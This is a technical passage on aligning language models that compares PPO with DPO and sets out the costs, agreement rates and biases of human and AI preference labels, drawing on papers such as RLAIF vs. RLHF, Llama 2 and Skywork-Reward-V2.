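Some comparisons show hardly any difference between PPO and DPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) tested both on several small models and averaged the scores over eight kinds of task. PPO did better on SmolLM-3B, by 4.94 to 4.70, and DPO did better on Llama-3.2-3B, by 6.45 to 6.23. On a third model, DPO scored 7.39 and PPO 7.37. Neither method changed any model's score by more than 0.14 points, so the experiment gives no reason to use the more expensive PPO, but it was also unlikely to reveal a large advantage.

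Other direct methods were less predictable. SimPO had the highest score on Llama-3.2-3B and the lowest on SmolLM-3B. ORPO, which needs no reference model, reduced Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12.

PPO's results also depend on the quality of the reward model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that PPO was so sensitive to the reward model that the team trained versions of it for one, two and three passes over the data. When the reward model overfitted, the penalty for moving away from the reference model stopped working, and the policy repeated high-scoring tokens. DPO has no separate reward model to tune, but its settings and data still need testing.

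*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that PPO costs four to eight times as much as direct methods. It recommends PPO when the preference data cover too little or the model needs to go beyond them, and it recommends SimPO for most developers with moderate computing resources and reasonable data.

None of these experiments compared the two methods with equal computing. In the time Ivison and colleagues needed for one PPO run and its reward model, they could have run DPO about nine times, with different datasets or settings. Since the choice of data made a larger difference than the choice of algorithm, a developer who hasn't yet compared datasets would probably gain more by starting there. If the data are already good and new labels are expensive, a round of online DPO is a cheaper next step than PPO because it can reuse the existing labels and doesn't need a value model.

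## The price of human and AI comparisons for language models

A round of online DPO can reuse existing labels, but collecting those labels in the first place costs money. Human labels for language models cost far more than the 2017 Atari labels, partly because reading takes longer than watching a clip. The Atari labels cost less than a cent each.

### What one human comparison costs

To compare two summaries of a Reddit post, a person has to read the post and both summaries, about 304 words on average in one widely used dataset. At 240 words a minute this takes 76 seconds, so one person can label about 47 pairs an hour, compared with 750 pairs of Atari clips. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated the price from Google Cloud's rate for human labelling, about 11 cents per 50 words:

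304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

Shorter texts cost less to label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $416 for 5,000 labels on TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents each, but the labellers only had to classify single comments. For chat responses, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of $1.30 per comparison, calculated by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by its roughly 45,000 conversations. That figure covers workers' pay but not the work of recruiting, training and checking them.

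*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower range of 10 to 70 cents per pair, with each pair taking between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the effort lasted about nine months. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. Many pairs on mathematics, programming or specialist subjects were too hard for people without expertise in them, so the team used language models with search tools instead of hiring experts.

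The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of a human label at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Companies usually buy labels through vendors, and a small contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $1 to $10 per label, $500,000 buys 50,000 to 500,000 labels. Buyers tend to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out the instructions. If a buyer discards a fifth of the labels, each remaining one costs 25% more.

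### Disagreement between labellers

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the estimate for the Reddit summaries is 73% to 77%. Banerjee and colleagues had two of their own team judge 50 pairs of chat responses and 50 pairs of summaries. The two agreed on 80% of the chat pairs but only 60% of the summaries. Since people who answer at random also agree about half the time, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

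κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.58 for the chat pairs and 0.21 for the summaries.

Asking more people about each pair reduces the noise but costs more. Suppose every labeller has the same chance of giving the more popular answer on any pair. An agreement rate of 73% then implies that this chance is about 84%, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A majority vote of three people gives the more popular answer 93% of the time, but costs three times as much as a single label. The money for the two extra votes could instead buy labels for two more pairs. Ouyang and colleagues usually paid for only one opinion per pair. Extra votes help least on close pairs, where opinion is almost evenly split.

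### Llama 2 and its million comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta built an open chat model with 1,418,091 human comparisons. Meta first paid people to write good responses. It stopped at 27,540 because the model's own responses were often about as good, and put more effort into comparisons instead.

Each annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model and picked one. They also said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. A plain label doesn't record how strong a preference is, so Meta used the four grades to set a margin, which it subtracted in the logistic formula:

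P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B − margin)))

The margin is larger for a clear preference, so the reward model has to put the two scores further apart to fit the label. The grades can also be used to identify labels that are hard to predict. On helpfulness, the reward model matched the annotator's choice 81% of the time when the annotator rated one response significantly better, but only 55% when the annotator rated the difference negligible.

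The labels arrived in 14 weekly batches of about 100,000 each. To keep the reward model accurate as the chat model changed, Meta collected new comparisons from the latest models before each round of training. In each round, Meta sampled several responses to each prompt from the chat model and trained it on the one that the reward model scored highest. Meta later added PPO. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with the last batches, even after a million labels.

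Meta's paper gives no price. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an outside estimate of about $8 million, or $5.64 per comparison. The average comparison involved about 1,030 tokens of conversation and responses, or about 775 words. At the rate Lee and colleagues used, the cost for reading alone would be roughly $1.70 per comparison, or $2.4 million in total. Writing prompts, holding multi-turn conversations and checking quality would add to this.

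### What an AI label costs

Lee and colleagues gave the same kind of pairs to PaLM 2, a Google language model. They prompted it with instructions, the original text and both responses, and had it explain its reasoning before choosing. The label was the model's probability of answering "1" or "2", so it could be 60–40 instead of all or nothing. They ran each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaged the results.

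They estimated the cost using GPT-4's prices in 2023, with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

Labelling all 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset would therefore cost about $5,300 with AI and $62,000 with people. AI labels have since become cheaper:

| Task | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two summaries, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 |
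| Comparing two chat responses, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.01 |
| Classifying a TikTok comment, 2026 | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Textbook estimate, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 |

The one cent for chat responses, from Banerjee and colleagues, even includes writing the conversation and both responses.

To find out what the cheaper labels were worth, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs. They then trained a policy against each, and people judged the responses:

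| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Chat response preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Response judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

Human and AI labels differed significantly only in harmlessness, where AI labels gave better results. The starting model's responses were harmless 64% of the time.

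The results also show that labels are hard to judge without training a policy. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's preferences between summaries less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74% against 79%), yet its policy was about as good. In a test of two prompts for the AI labeller, the labels that agreed more with people's led to a less accurate reward model but a better policy, whose summaries people preferred 59% of the time.

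### Errors and biases in AI labels

One error is easy to measure. If a labeller prefers the first response, it should prefer the second when the two swap places. Lee and colleagues counted how often three sizes of PaLM 2 stuck with the same position instead:

| Labeller | Same position after swapping | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | 78.0% |
| Small | 21% | 73.8% |
| Extra small | 56% | 62.7% |

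When the large model chose the same position in both orders, it was nearly always the first, while for the extra-small model it was nearly always the second. Averaging over both orders cancels much of this bias but doubles the cost.

Lee and colleagues measured the large model's 78% agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident. Those pairs are probably easier, so the model may not be better than people, who agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, GPT-4 picked the same response as the annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 63% for Meta's reward model.

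According to the textbook, AI labels tend to be less noisy than human labels but more biased. Repeated votes can average out noise, but they don't remove a bias that affects every vote. Banerjee and colleagues asked their AI labeller about each pair 32 times, and on chat responses 92% of the votes matched the majority for their pair. The labeller was therefore consistent, but this doesn't show that people would agree with it. The votes accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on about 105,000 chat pairs. Two votes per pair, one for each order of the responses, would have cost about $66. Lee and colleagues found that averaging over 16 sampled explanations lowered agreement with people from 78% to between 73% and 76%.

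People and AI can make up for each other's mistakes. The Skywork team relabelled pairs that people had already checked carefully, and measured how often each method gave the same answer:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

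The people who made the original labels were allowed to use language models and search engines, which may favour the combined methods. Still, AI alone did worst, especially on subjective pairs, and the team did not get satisfactory results from fully automatic labelling.

### Spending a fixed budget

At these prices, $400 buys about 300 human comparisons of chat responses or 39,000 AI ones. Banerjee and colleagues tested which is the better purchase by spending the same amount on human or AI data to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO.

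AI data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. With one model, Olmo 3, the win rate on chat fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000. Human data did little for chat below $1,000. At $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, it overtook the best AI result for two of the three models. On summaries it never caught up. For Qwen 2.5, a small number of human comparisons even did harm:

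| Human comparisons of summaries | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The assumed price of human labels hardly affects the conclusion. Even at 10 cents each, the bottom of Skywork's range, 10,000 human comparisons would cost $1,000, which is more than the cost of the AI data needed to reach its best results.

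But the datasets in the experiment differ in their responses as well as their labels. The human summary data date from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the AI data. A language model also judged the results, although it agreed with the two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. Lee and colleagues used the same pairs for human and AI labels and found little difference on summaries. Much of the AI data's advantage on that task may therefore come from better responses rather than better labels.

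Human data vary in quality too. One of the human datasets infers preferences from Reddit scores, which also tend to be higher for jokes and for comments that many people happen to see. Training on it made all three models worse. Lee and colleagues had also tried this dataset, and after correcting for length they saw no meaningful improvement with either human or AI labels.

Simply mixing human and AI comparisons has not helped. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the two in several ways, and no mixture had a higher average win rate than the better source alone. Lee and colleagues got no improvement from adding AI labels to human ones.

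Choosing which pairs people see may work better. The Skywork team concentrated its labelling on pairs like those its reward model got wrong or scored with low confidence. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, an earlier method that predicts how well a reward model would perform with different divisions of the pairs between human and AI labellers, then picks the best division. Its tests covered reward models and best-of-N sampling, but not DPO or reinforcement learning. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out how to divide a budget between correct answers written by people and people's preferences between AI answers. Its method is designed for statistical estimates rather than training a chatbot.

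### How many labels are enough

Labeling costs depend on what the labels are for, and a few hundred can be enough to adapt a model to one set of preferences. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses 500 labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The probe then labels the remaining pairs for DPO. This worked about as well as DPO with 1,000 to 2,500 real labels. At $1.30 per label, the probe saves $650 to $2,600.

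Choosing informative prompts can reduce the number of comparisons needed. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training with DPO on a selected 10% of the UltraFeedback dataset beat training on all of it by 0.6 to 1.8 points on three measures. The paper describes the dataset's preference labels as human, but an AI model produced them, so the result may not carry over to noisier human labels.

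A general-purpose reward model needs far more comparisons. The Skywork team found that 290,000 carefully selected pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million unselected pairs to the team's initial data had brought almost no improvement.

The team also sketches a $50,000 plan for reaching that level, with $25,000 for 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each and $25,000 for 500,000 AI labels at 5 cents each. The plan then adds several million automatically checked pairs at a cent each, which would exceed the budget by tens of thousands of dollars.

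### How the training method changes the bill

A reward model can score new responses without new labels. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning, because the agent also improves using behaviour that nobody has labelled. The saving on labels is limited, since Meta still needed new comparisons to keep Llama 2's reward model accurate.

DPO needs newly labelled pairs when its dataset no longer resembles the model's responses. Labelling the 128,000 pairs in a run the size of Tang and colleagues' would cost about $166,000 with human labels at $1.30 each, or about $1,300 with AI labels at one cent each. Cheap AI labels therefore matter most for direct methods that train on fresh responses. Labelling the new pairs with a reward model, as Swamy and colleagues did, avoids this cost until the reward model becomes outdated.

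Policy-set methods also produce a reusable reward, but Knox and colleagues did not test theirs on language models.

Developers can make some preference pairs without a labeller. Delta learning is one way, and in mathematics a program can pair a correct answer with a wrong one. For a prompt such as "write a poem in which every sentence starts with g", a developer can generate one response to the full prompt and another to the prompt without the instruction about the letter, and mark the first as preferred.

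Lee and colleagues also tried training without labels or a reward model, using a language model to score each response from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same AI labeller. This method has no reward model to become outdated, but the language model must score every response. At one cent per response, scoring the 256,000 responses used in InstructGPT's PPO run would cost about $2,560, and the developer would have to pay that again for every run.

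Human labels also take time to arrive. Vendors schedule work on mathematics and programming weeks in advance and take several more weeks to deliver it. By then the developer may have a newer model that no longer writes responses like the ones labeled.
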